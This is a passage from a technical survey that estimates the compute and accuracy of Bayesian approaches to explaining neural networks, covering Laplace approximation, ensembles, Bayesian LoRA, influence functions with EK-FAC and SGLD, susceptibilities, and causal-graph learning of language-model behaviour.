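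Sommer and Rügamer estimate that, even after sampling, predictions can take up to 1,000 times as much compute as with one network. An explanation multiplies this by the number of runs it needs. Sommer and Rügamer want researchers to compress large sets of samples into smaller ones. They concede that nobody can guarantee the chains have converged, and that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners. But they point out that most practitioners can't train such models either.

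### Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights ŵ:

q(w) = N(ŵ, Σ), Σ = [−∇²f(ŵ)]⁻¹

The matrix ∇²f contains the second derivatives of f, which measure how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak in each direction. The method needs no retraining, but it ignores every other peak and assumes that this one is bell-shaped.

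For 8 billion weights, Σ has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take 128 million terabytes to store at two bytes each. Inverting a matrix takes on the order of the cube of its width in operations, or about 40 million years on the example's chip. Practical versions leave most of the matrix out:

- A diagonal approximation keeps one variance per weight, or 16 GB in the example, and drops all correlations between weights.
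- A Kronecker-factored approximation drops correlations between layers and builds each layer's block from two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores about 34 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴.
- A last-layer approximation treats all the earlier layers as known exactly.

In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) tested these versions on explanations. Their network has 164,464 weights and classifies faults in the voltage of a power grid. To explain an answer, they blank out 73 overlapping stretches of the signal, one at a time, and measure how the output changes. Each network evaluates these 73 altered signals and the original, so 100 sampled networks require 7,400 evaluations.

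Sampling all the weights, with a diagonal approximation, took 27.7 seconds per explanation on eight processor cores. Sampling only the last layer took 0.11 seconds, about the same as an ordinary explanation without uncertainty. The program runs the earlier layers once for each version of the signal and reuses the results for all 100 sampled versions of the last layer. Preparing the approximation took about an hour for the whole network and between 25 seconds and 6 minutes for the last layer.

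The same method would work on a language model. Suppose an attribution needs 1,000 masked prompts and 100 sampled networks. Running all 100 networks in full takes 67 minutes in the example. Sampling only the last layer takes barely more than the 40 seconds needed for one network, provided the output is the probability of a single token. However, the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 525 million weights, because it scores some 128,000 possible tokens, so a full covariance matrix is infeasible even for that layer. The intervals also leave out any change that retraining would have made to what the earlier layers extract from the prompt.

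The accuracy of the explanations barely improved. In the 5th-percentile map from the full network, 65.6% of the score fell on the faulty part of the signal, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary explanation, but the map's highest-scoring points overlapped less with the fault. An ensemble of five networks reached 66.7% with no significant loss of overlap.

The width of the intervals is a bigger concern. The method needs a prior strength, and Chen and colleagues tried two reasonable rules for choosing it. For the last layer with full covariance, a standard measure of disagreement among the sampled networks was 0.249 under one rule and 1.145 under the other. For the five separately trained networks, it was 0.004. Accuracy was about 99.3% in all three cases, so it can't be used to determine which spread is right.

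### Variational inference and ensembles

Variational inference can use the same bell-shaped family but fits the widths during training. The simplest version treats the weights as independent, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each one, and maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards networks that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the prior p. Each training step draws weights from q and runs the usual forward and backward pass, so the compute is similar to ordinary training. Storing two numbers per weight takes 32 GB in the example. The method ignores correlations between weights and normally covers only one peak of the posterior. It agreed least with HMC of the approximate posteriors in the table above.

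An ensemble consists of M networks trained separately from different random starts. As a posterior it amounts to

q(w) = (1/M) Σ δ(w − w_m)

which puts a probability of 1/M on each trained network and zero on everything else. It finds several peaks but ignores the spread around each one. Izmailov and colleagues found that 50 networks matched HMC's predictions better than variational inference did. The training runs are completely independent, so they can all happen at once. But 30 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model still take 30 times the training compute, which few organisations would pay for just to put error bars on explanations.

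Researchers can use models that others have already trained. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) relies partly on published families, such as Pythia and DataDecide, with members that differ only in random seed. It also pairs Qwen 2.5 models with Qwen 3 models of similar size. The two models in a pair can also differ in training data, procedure and architecture, so their disagreement reflects more than uncertainty about the weights.

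### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by leaving each large weight matrix W₀ alone and adding a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they have 65,536 entries. A Bayesian version puts a posterior on B and A only. Rank-8 adapters for every matrix inside the layers of the example model have about 21 million weights, so 30 samples take 1.3 GB instead of 480 GB. But each sample changes the calculation in every layer, so an explanation that uses 30 samples still takes 30 times as many full runs as one that uses a single set of weights.

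The results for predictions are good:

- Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, worked with models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. Their method added about 420,000 parameters and took 1.2 times the compute of ordinary LoRA training. It reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by up to 84%.
- Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, add noise that depends on the input, with little extra compute. In predicting an electronic property of porous crystals, their uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors better than an ensemble of LoRA models did.
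- Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, randomly switch off some of the ranks, which leaves far fewer unknowns than a posterior over all the adapter weights. They report excellent calibration with no loss of accuracy.

*Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, with LoRA and then applied a diagonal Laplace approximation to its small output layer. When the model could leave low-confidence questions unanswered, its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher than without the approximation.

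All of these methods take the pretrained weights as given. They capture the uncertainty left after fine-tuning, but not how a different pretraining run might have turned out. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned has no adapter, so these methods don't apply to it.

The language-model results also concern predictions. Bykov and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested explanations, but on much smaller image and signal classifiers. Good uncertainty estimates for predictions don't guarantee good ones for explanations. When Chen and colleagues moved from simulated signals to recordings from a real power grid, uncertainty in the predictions separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 to 1.00 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The spread of the explanations scored only 0.54 to 0.73. That spread may still have been right, because an unfamiliar signal doesn't necessarily have a more uncertain explanation.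 A more direct test would be to fine-tune a language model many times with different seeds and count how often the new explanations fall inside the intervals computed from the first one. Such a test could use a collection like the 200 copies in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*.

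## Sampling near the trained weights to explain a language model

The samplers in the previous section were meant to cover the range of networks that training might have produced. A sampler can also start at the trained weights, stay close to them and record how the model's predictions change together. This gives information about the network people actually use, such as which training examples affected an output and which components matter for a certain kind of text.

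These methods use the model's loss on each example, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. A lower loss means a better prediction.

### Influence functions

Suppose each training example i has a multiplier cᵢ, which is 1 in ordinary training, 0 if someone removes the example and 2 if it counts twice. Training looks for the weights that minimise

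L(w) = Σ cᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. The query is the output that a researcher wants to explain, and ℓ_q is its loss. The influence of example i on the query is the rate at which ℓ_q changes when cᵢ changes and the weights move to the new minimum.

At the trained weights ŵ, the gradient of L is zero. Raising cᵢ by a tiny amount δ adds δ∇ℓᵢ to it. To bring the gradient back to zero, the weights have to move by −δH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Multiplying this move by the query's own gradient gives the change in the query's loss, so

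influence(i, q) = −∇ℓ_q(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ)

A negative influence means that counting the example more heavily would lower the query's loss, so the example helped the model produce that output.

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, but inverting H is impractical. For 8 billion weights, H is as large as the full covariance matrix in the Laplace approximation, which would take about 40 million years to invert on the example's chip.

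H may not have an inverse. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the data require uv = 1. Doubling u and halving v doesn't change the output, so the loss is flat along the curve uv = 1. If the loss is ½(uv − 1)², all four entries of H equal 1 at u = v = 1, so H has two identical rows and no inverse. Large networks have many such flat directions. The usual remedy is to add a small number γ to each diagonal entry of H, which makes the inverse exist but also changes the answer.

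### The EK-FAC approximation

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It builds an approximate inverse in four steps:

1. Replace H with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients and so never has negative curvature.
2. Treat each layer separately and build its block from two small matrices, as in the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation.
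3. Estimate the two small matrices. In a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient of the weights is the product of a and g, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC averages aaᵀ and ggᵀ separately over many examples and combines the two averages. To invert the block, it only has to invert the two small matrices.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the small matrices, which are the directions each one merely stretches, and measure the amount of stretch again from the data.

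The fourth step takes time proportional to the cube of each matrix's width. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such matrix operations the main bottleneck of the fit. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies this work by eight but the number of weights only by four. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose widest small matrices have 14,336 rows, the cubes add up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, equal to 19 forward passes. Even if finding eigenvectors takes hundreds of times longer than this, it should take less time than running the model on a million examples to measure the averages.

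The small matrices for this model have about 25 billion entries in total and take up 49 GB at two bytes per entry, three times as much as the weights. EK-FAC also handles only linear and convolutional layers, and fitting it on more data does not remove the errors from steps 1 to 3.

### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by using a posterior over weights instead of a single best setting:

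p(w) ∝ exp(−Σ cᵢ ℓᵢ(w)) × prior(w)

They then ask how the query's average loss under this posterior changes with cᵢ. Written out, the average is

E[ℓ_q] = ∫ ℓ_q(w) e^(−L(w)) prior(w) dw / ∫ e^(−L(w)) prior(w) dw

Differentiating the numerator with respect to cᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ, which contributes −E[ℓ_q ℓᵢ]. Differentiating the denominator contributes +E[ℓ_q] E[ℓᵢ]. Together they give

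∂E[ℓ_q]/∂cᵢ = −Cov(ℓ_q, ℓᵢ)

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains the Bayesian influence function with a cloud of sampled networks. Counting an example more heavily shifts probability from the networks that predict it badly to those that predict it well. If the networks that gain probability also predict the query well, the query's average loss falls.

For instance, suppose three sampled networks have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on a training example and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 on the query. The covariance is 0.03, so the influence is −0.03. The calculation doesn't use a Hessian, and flat directions cause no trouble. When the posterior is bell-shaped, the leading term of the covariance is the classical formula.

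### The localized posterior and SGLD

Since the full posterior is too expensive to sample, Kreer and colleagues use a localized one:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L̄(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − ŵ‖² )

L̄ is the average training loss. The second term pulls the samples back towards ŵ, and γ sets how strongly. nβ is roughly how many examples' worth of evidence the posterior uses. In Kreer and colleagues' experiments, nβ ranges from 10 to 2,000 and γ from 300 to 50,000.

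SGLD draws samples by repeating one update:

w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L̄_B(w) + γ(w − ŵ) ] + √ε × noise

Here ε is the step size, L̄_B is the average loss on a small random batch of training text, and the noise is one normally distributed number per weight. Like the newer samplers in the previous section, SGLD has no acceptance step, so nothing corrects its errors.

The basic algorithm has five steps:

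1. Set w to the trained weights ŵ.
2. Run the model forward on every training example of interest and every query, and record the losses.
3. Take one SGLD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chain has enough draws, then start other chains from ŵ with fresh noise.
5. For each pair of a training example and a query, compute the covariance of their losses over all the draws, and reverse the sign.

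Some versions discard the first draws or take many SGLD steps between recorded draws. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues let only some of the weights vary, usually those in the attention layers.

### Comparing the costs

| | Bayesian influence | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | none | fitting examples × parameters, plus the cube of each layer's width |
| Scoring | draws × (training examples + queries) × parameters | training examples × queries × parameters |
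| Extra storage | one loss per draw and example | two small matrices per layer |

Suppose a researcher wants to know how 10,000 training sequences influenced 100 outputs of the 8-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 draws, the Bayesian method needs 1,000 × 10,100 = 10.1 million forward passes, which take 4.7 chip-days at 0.04 seconds each. With batches of 32 sequences, the gradient steps add about an hour. The forward passes can run in parallel, and so can separate chains. With more than 40,000 chips, one for each sequence in each chain, four chains of 250 steps could finish in about 30 seconds of pure computation.

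Fitting EK-FAC on a million sequences of the same length takes about 33 chip-hours. Scoring the million pairs takes another 33 if the program recomputes the training gradient for every pair, but far less if it can store all 100 query gradients, at 16 GB each, and compare each training gradient with all of them at once. EK-FAC therefore needs at most about 2.8 chip-days, plus the time for the matrix operations, and probably requires less compute in this example.

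The Bayesian method is faster for small, one-off questions. With 1,000 training sequences and 10 outputs, it takes about 12 hours, while the EK-FAC fit still takes 33 hours. But once the fit is done, answering the same question with EK-FAC takes 20 minutes.

The Bayesian method also suits questions about individual tokens. Each forward pass yields a loss for every token, so the same draws can be used to measure how each training token influenced each output token. A straightforward EK-FAC version would need a separate scoring pass for every query token. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, the token-level method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

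Kreer and colleagues timed the Bayesian method and EK-FAC on several Pythia models, using four chips to trace 18 outputs back to 400 training sequences of 150 tokens. For the largest models, the Bayesian method with 2,000 draws was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of chip memory. The gap grew with model size because EK-FAC first had to be fitted on a million pieces of text. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the results of that fit took up 44 GB of disk space.

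The number of passes explains only a small part of this hundredfold difference. The Bayesian run needs about as much compute as 1 million forward passes, and one pass of fitting over a million sequences needs about as much as 3 million. The matrix operations and a memory-saving option that moved part of the EK-FAC computation from the chips to the computer's ordinary processors may account for some of the rest. A different implementation could therefore change the ratio substantially.

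Explaining a new output normally requires running the sampler again. A company could instead save the 1,000 sampled copies of the weights, which would take up 16 TB, and each copy's losses on the training examples. It could then explain a new output with 1,000 forward passes, which would take 40 seconds plus the time to load the weights.

Neither method searched the whole training set in these comparisons. Kreer and colleagues point to TrackStar as the most complete option. It compresses the gradient of every training example in advance. Researchers have applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text, but the stored gradients can take up to 87 TB.

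### Retraining tests

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data changed, so the best test is to retrain on changed data. Kreer and colleagues retrained a 2-million-weight image classifier 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used the influence scores to predict the losses on test images and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

The Bayesian method and EK-FAC did about equally well, and both beat two simpler methods. The Bayesian method did slightly better than EK-FAC with little data and slightly worse with a lot. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small model. The scores changed substantially from one random seed to another. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either this test is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

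The results for a language model were worse. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, 100 times on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The average correlations were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.22 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.20 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.11 |

Gradient similarity multiplies the two gradients together and leaves out H, so it needs neither a fit nor a sampler. The Bayesian score was the best the researchers found in a wide search over settings. They attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it. They did not run a retraining test on the larger Pythia models, where the speed advantage was greatest, because it would have taken too much computation.

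### Susceptibilities

The same kind of sampling can show what the parts of a network do. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component C to a token y in a context x as

χ = −Cov( L_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L̄(w) )

where L_C(w) is the rise in the model's average loss when only the weights in C vary, and ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. After Baker and colleagues subtract the average for each component, a negative value means that changes to C that harm the model overall also tend to harm this prediction. C therefore probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that C makes the token less likely.

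Baker and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They computed each head's susceptibilities to thousands of tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation. One pattern distinguished the induction circuit, a group of heads that continue repeated text by copying what followed the earlier occurrence. However, the leading pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, because the heads responded in nearly the same way. The informative differences between heads are therefore small, so the sampling has to be accurate enough to detect them.

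In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used these differences to change how a model learns. They gave more or less weight to the tokens associated with the induction circuit and retrained the small model. The circuit formed earlier or later depending on the direction of the change, as predicted from the susceptibilities.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 token sequences and 32 components of Pythia-14M, then grouped sequences with similar values. This produced 510 clusters, and most of a random sample of 30 had a recognisable theme. The asterisk fell into different clusters depending on whether it meant multiplication or formatting, and "will", "must" and "should" fell into the same one. About half of the clusters matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break a model's activations into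 simpler parts.

Larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. In these models, the members of each of the original 510 clusters were still closer to one another than the members of random sets were. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be harder to sample, although noisier distances between points and a wider range of learned patterns could also explain the lower numbers.

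Setting nβ to zero tests whether the posterior matters, because it removes the training data from the update and leaves only random noise around the trained weights. Using noise alone would save a lot of computation, since it needs no gradients or sequential steps. But it produced only 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. For this model, the gradients provided information that noise alone did not.

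Gordon and colleagues didn't record the exact computing time, but each run finished within five days. They used 16 chips for Pythia-14M and 40 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so each run took at most 80 chip-days for the smaller model and 200 for the larger.

Susceptibilities of components take more compute than influence scores because each component needs its own sampling run, in which only its weights vary. With the settings used for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, sampling one component of the 8-billion-parameter example takes 64,000 SGLD steps on batches of 16 sequences, or about 34 hours on one chip. Sampling all 1,024 heads takes roughly four chip-years, not counting forward passes on the text under study. With one chip for each of the 4,096 chains, it takes about eight and a half hours. Activation patching tests the same heads in 41 seconds, but only for one prompt.

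### How accurate is local sampling?

Even with 1,000 independent draws from a perfect sampler, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses has a typical error of about 0.03. Among 10,000 irrelevant training examples, the highest estimated correlation would be about 0.12 by chance. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones.

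A more serious concern is that SGLD may not sample from the right distribution. With the plain update, a chain takes roughly 2/(εγ) steps to lose the influence of its starting point in directions that the data don't constrain. For the settings in the Pythia speed comparison, that is about 1,300 steps, but each chain ran for only 500. Longer chains may not be enough. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. Even simple networks with several layers violate this assumption.

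They therefore built a benchmark from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row, much like the model with u and v. For these networks, mathematicians can calculate the local learning coefficient λ exactly. It describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the volume of settings whose loss is within e of the minimum is proportional to e^λ. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2. In the example with u and v, the data determine only one direction out of two, so λ is ½ instead of 1. A sampler estimates it as

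λ̂ = nβ ( E[L̄(w)] − L̄(ŵ) )

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Each sampler got the right answer on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight based on the size of recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates without any obvious warning, while RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly when the step was too large. Kreer and colleagues and Gordon and colleagues both use RMSProp-SGLD.

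A sampler could do well on the benchmark and still give poor influence scores, because λ depends on the average loss over all the draws, whereas influence scores and susceptibilities depend on the covariances between particular losses.

Researchers also have to choose ε, γ and nβ. More computation can't settle the choice of γ and nβ, because they are part of the definition of the localized posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates of λ for the same model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, so estimates are comparable only if the settings are identical. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the researchers tried many combinations and inspected plots of the loss by eye. Better samplers may help with the step size ε. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice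 Based Discretisation* (2026) describes one that suppresses the large jumps that small batches can cause.

For larger language models, there may be no good value of γ. When γ is 300, as in the Pythia speed comparison and Gordon and colleagues' study, the localizing term alone would let each weight vary with a standard deviation of about 0.06. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard settings moved the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times their own size and changed its predictions, so the samples did not describe the model under study. When γ was large enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the localizing term and not the data.

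Ji and colleagues instead varied one component at a time and used only weight settings that preserved the predictions. They compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit that they had identified separately by intervening on the model. During training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component correlated with changes in its causal effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared. EK-FAC also approximates curvature, so it's unclear how much sampling adds to EK-FAC in a model of this size.

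The best evidence that local sampling works on a large model comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. This one favoured long, heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on three sets of test questions, then reweighted the pairs to reduce the bias and retrained the model. They did not need a separate walk for each component because they measured the whole model's losses.

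Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on questions where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88% to 74% where the correct answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the estimates contained useful information beyond length. But the researchers chose the target and strength of the reweighting by trying several options on the same benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates can help determine a useful direction for the reweighting, but not that they accurately predict the size of each example's effect.

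## Learning a causal graph of a model's behaviour

Influence scores and susceptibilities describe training examples and model components, but a doctor who wants to know how a model diagnoses migraine needs an explanation in terms of concepts such as fever or light sensitivity. A causal graph can provide one. Its variables are the concepts and the model's answer, and its arrows show which concepts affect the answer and one another. Researchers have to infer this graph from the model's behaviour on many texts.

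### Building the graph from the model's own texts

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, build such graphs for classification tasks in four phases:

1. The model classifies every text. Its answers replace the original labels, so the graph describes the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.
2. The model reads small batches of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. It then marks which classes each concept supports in each text. The program drops concepts that rarely separate the classes and keeps at most five.
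3. The model rewrites the texts many times, changing one concept at a time.
4. An algorithm called σ-CG infers the graph from the annotated texts. It allows loops between concepts, unlike most methods for causal discovery. The answer can have only incoming arrows.

The third phase is needed because the original texts cover too few combinations of concept values. With three possible diseases, a concept can support any subset of them, which gives it 2³ = 8 possible values. Five concepts have 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations of values, and the 1,448 patient descriptions in one of the data sets cover at most about 4% of these.

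Each original text starts a chain of edits. Suppose a patient reports a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the model treats the light sensitivity as evidence of migraine. The program prompts the model to weaken that link and leave the other concepts unchanged. The model might remove the mention of light and write that the headache started this morning, then annotate the new text. The program accepts the edit if the target concept changed as requested and no more than one or two others changed. If not, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. The next edit starts from the accepted text. The chain goes through all the concepts 11 times.

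With five concepts, a chain has 55 edits. Each attempt at an edit takes one call to write the text and another to annotate it, so a chain needs from 110 calls if every first attempt succeeds to 660 if every attempt fails. A thousand starting texts need 110,000 to 660,000 calls, or fewer if one call handles several texts. If each call reads and writes 1,000 tokens in total, the 8-billion-parameter example needs 1.2 to 7.3 hours of chip time. The real figure would be higher, because a model uses the chip less efficiently when it writes, one token at a time, than when it reads. Chains can run in parallel, but the calls within a chain have to run in order, so at two seconds per call the shortest possible time is about 4 to 22 minutes.

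The procedure resembles MCMC, but it accepts an edit if the edit worked, regardless of how probable the new text is under a target distribution. It therefore doesn't sample from a posterior, and its output is a single graph without probabilities.

### Do the graphs describe the model?

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested three models on the patient descriptions, 2,096 film reviews and 395 comparisons, each between two answers to a Reddit question. For the comparisons, they built a separate graph for each question, because the reasons for preferring a recipe have little to do with the reasons for preferring a piece of code. They also ran every comparison in both orders, because swapping the two answers changed the model's choice in more than 30% of cases.

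Nobody knows the true graphs, so the researchers tested whether a concept's parents (the variables with arrows into it) help to predict it. They did the same for the model's answer. The table shows how accurately a simple statistical model predicted the answer from its parents, then its average accuracy when it used sets of concepts that left out at least one parent.

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Comparisons |
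|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% / 61% | 80% / 77% | 79% / 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% / 59% | 84% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% / 56% | 80% / 75% | 64% / 62% |

The parents did better everywhere, but this is weak evidence that the arrows are causal. Many of the other sets are smaller than the parent set, which puts them at a disadvantage, and a concept can predict the answer without affecting it. A stronger test could use the rewritten texts to check whether changing one parent changes the answer more often than changing a non-parent does. The graphs are also limited for diagnosis, because even the best one leaves a third of the model's answers unpredicted.

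Adding the rewritten texts to the training data improved predictions for all three models. But the researchers had expanded the test data with the same procedure, so the added training texts resembled the test texts more than the original ones did. The graphs stabilised as the chains grew longer. Those for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing, while a few arrows kept changing for GPT-OSS.

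The concepts in a graph may be less stable than the arrows between them. All three models found nearly the same symptoms in patient descriptions generated by a simulator with known symptoms, but for film reviews the only concept they shared was "enjoyment". Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the models reason. However, they extracted the concepts only once per model, and different batches could have produced different concepts. "Enjoyment" also explains very little, because it is almost another word for a positive review.

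The model also writes the edits, annotates them and decides whether they succeeded, so a systematic error in its annotations would affect every phase. The acceptance rule discards edits that change more than two other concepts, which would hide some of the effects of a concept that influences many others.

### LaPLACE

*LaPLACE* (Minn, 2023) had already used a graph to explain single predictions of models of tabular data. The method makes 5,000 altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. It then uses independence tests to find the prediction's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to the prediction. Finally, it learns a Bayesian network over these features, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents.

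LaPLACE's explanations were short, averaging about five or six features. Minn tested them by predicting the outcome from the chosen features alone. With a random forest on a simulated hospital-monitoring data set of 36 features, LaPLACE scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for LIME and 0.96 for SHAP. On criminal records with 27 features, LaPLACE scored 1.00 with all three classifiers, which suggests that one of the chosen features may nearly duplicate the outcome.

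In the 8-billion-parameter example, 5,000 runs would take 200 seconds. Minn says the search for the graph is the main computational burden and leaves faster parallel versions to future work. LaPLACE also allows arrows from the prediction to the features, although a model's output can't cause the input it was computed from. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues rule out such arrows in advance, which prevents this error and makes the search smaller.

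### How many graphs there are

The number of causal graphs on n variables follows from a recurrence, starting from a(0) = 1:

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n − k), for k from 1 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables that have no arrows pointing at them. Each of these can point to any of the other n − k variables, which gives the power of 2. The other variables can form any causal graph among themselves. The alternating signs correct for graphs that the formula would otherwise count more than once. For three variables, the formula gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25 graphs.

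| Variables | Causal graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that scored a billion causal graphs a second would need 133 years to score every possible graph of ten variables. For the 1,024 attention heads of the example model, the number of possible graphs has more than 157,000 digits.

Learning a graph of five concepts and an answer is a much smaller problem. Since the answer has no outgoing arrows, there are 29,281 × 2⁵ = 936,992 possible graphs without loops, and a computer could score them all. Nearly all the computation for a concept graph therefore goes into running the language model.

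With more variables, a program can search only some of the possible graphs. Chickering, Geiger and Heckerman proved in 1994 that finding the graph with the highest posterior probability is NP-hard, even when each variable is limited to two parents.

Constraint-based search uses independence tests instead of scores. It starts with a connection between every pair of variables, then removes each connection whose two variables are independent once some set of other variables is known. In the gas grill example, the knob gives no further information about the meat once the flame is known, so the search removes the direct connection between knob and meat.

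In the worst case, the search must test every pair of variables with every set of the other variables, which takes n(n − 1)/2 × 2^(n−2) tests for n variables. Ten variables require 11,520 tests, and twenty require about 50 million. Programs often limit the size of these sets, but 1,024 variables with sets of at most two still give about 270 billion possible tests. The search skips many of these once it has removed some connections.

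### A posterior over graphs

Several graphs may fit the data almost equally well. A posterior over graphs gives each one a probability, so a user can see that an arrow appears in, say, 95% of the probability or only 55%. Viinikka, Pensar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs*, also use it to estimate how strongly one variable affects another. If two plausible graphs imply different effects, the resulting distribution has two peaks. ("DAG", for directed acyclic graph, is the technical name for a graph without loops.)

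The posterior of a graph G is proportional to a product with one factor per variable:

p(G | data) ∝ Π πᵢ(parents of i)

Each factor πᵢ is a prior multiplied by a measure of how well a set of parents explains variable i. The hard part is again computing the evidence, which is the sum over all graphs of the product of these factors.

The simplest sampler adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that this sampler can have trouble moving between good graphs that differ in many arrows, because the graphs in between may be very improbable.

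Sampling orderings of the variables avoids some of this. Once the order is fixed and arrows can run only from earlier to later variables, the program can choose each variable's parents separately. The sum over graphs then becomes a product of small sums:

Σ p(G | data) ∝ Π ( Σ πᵢ(S) ), where S runs over all sets of variables before i

If the ordering of ten variables is fixed, scoring each variable's possible parents separately replaces a sum over 35 trillion graphs with scores for 1,023 sets of parents. Ten variables have 3.6 million possible orderings, far fewer than the number of graphs. Larger problems have too many orderings to sum over, as *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (2026) points out, so programs sample them with MCMC.

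But orderings introduce a bias. A graph with three variables and no arrows fits all six orderings, while a chain of three fits only one. If every ordering starts with equal weight, the empty graph counts six times as much as the chain. Viinikka and colleagues avoid this by sampling layers. Variables without parents form the first layer, and every later variable must have at least one parent in the layer just before its own. Each graph has exactly one such arrangement.

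The sums are still too long when a variable has many possible parents, so Viinikka and colleagues choose K candidate parents for each variable and store the sums in advance. For n variables, the storage grows in proportion to 3^K + 2^K × n, compared with 3^K × n for the previous method. With 107 variables and K = 15, the new method needs about 0.14 GB and the previous one 12 GB, at eight bytes per number and ignoring constant factors. The new method needs 29 GB at K = 20 and nearly 7 terabytes at K = 25.

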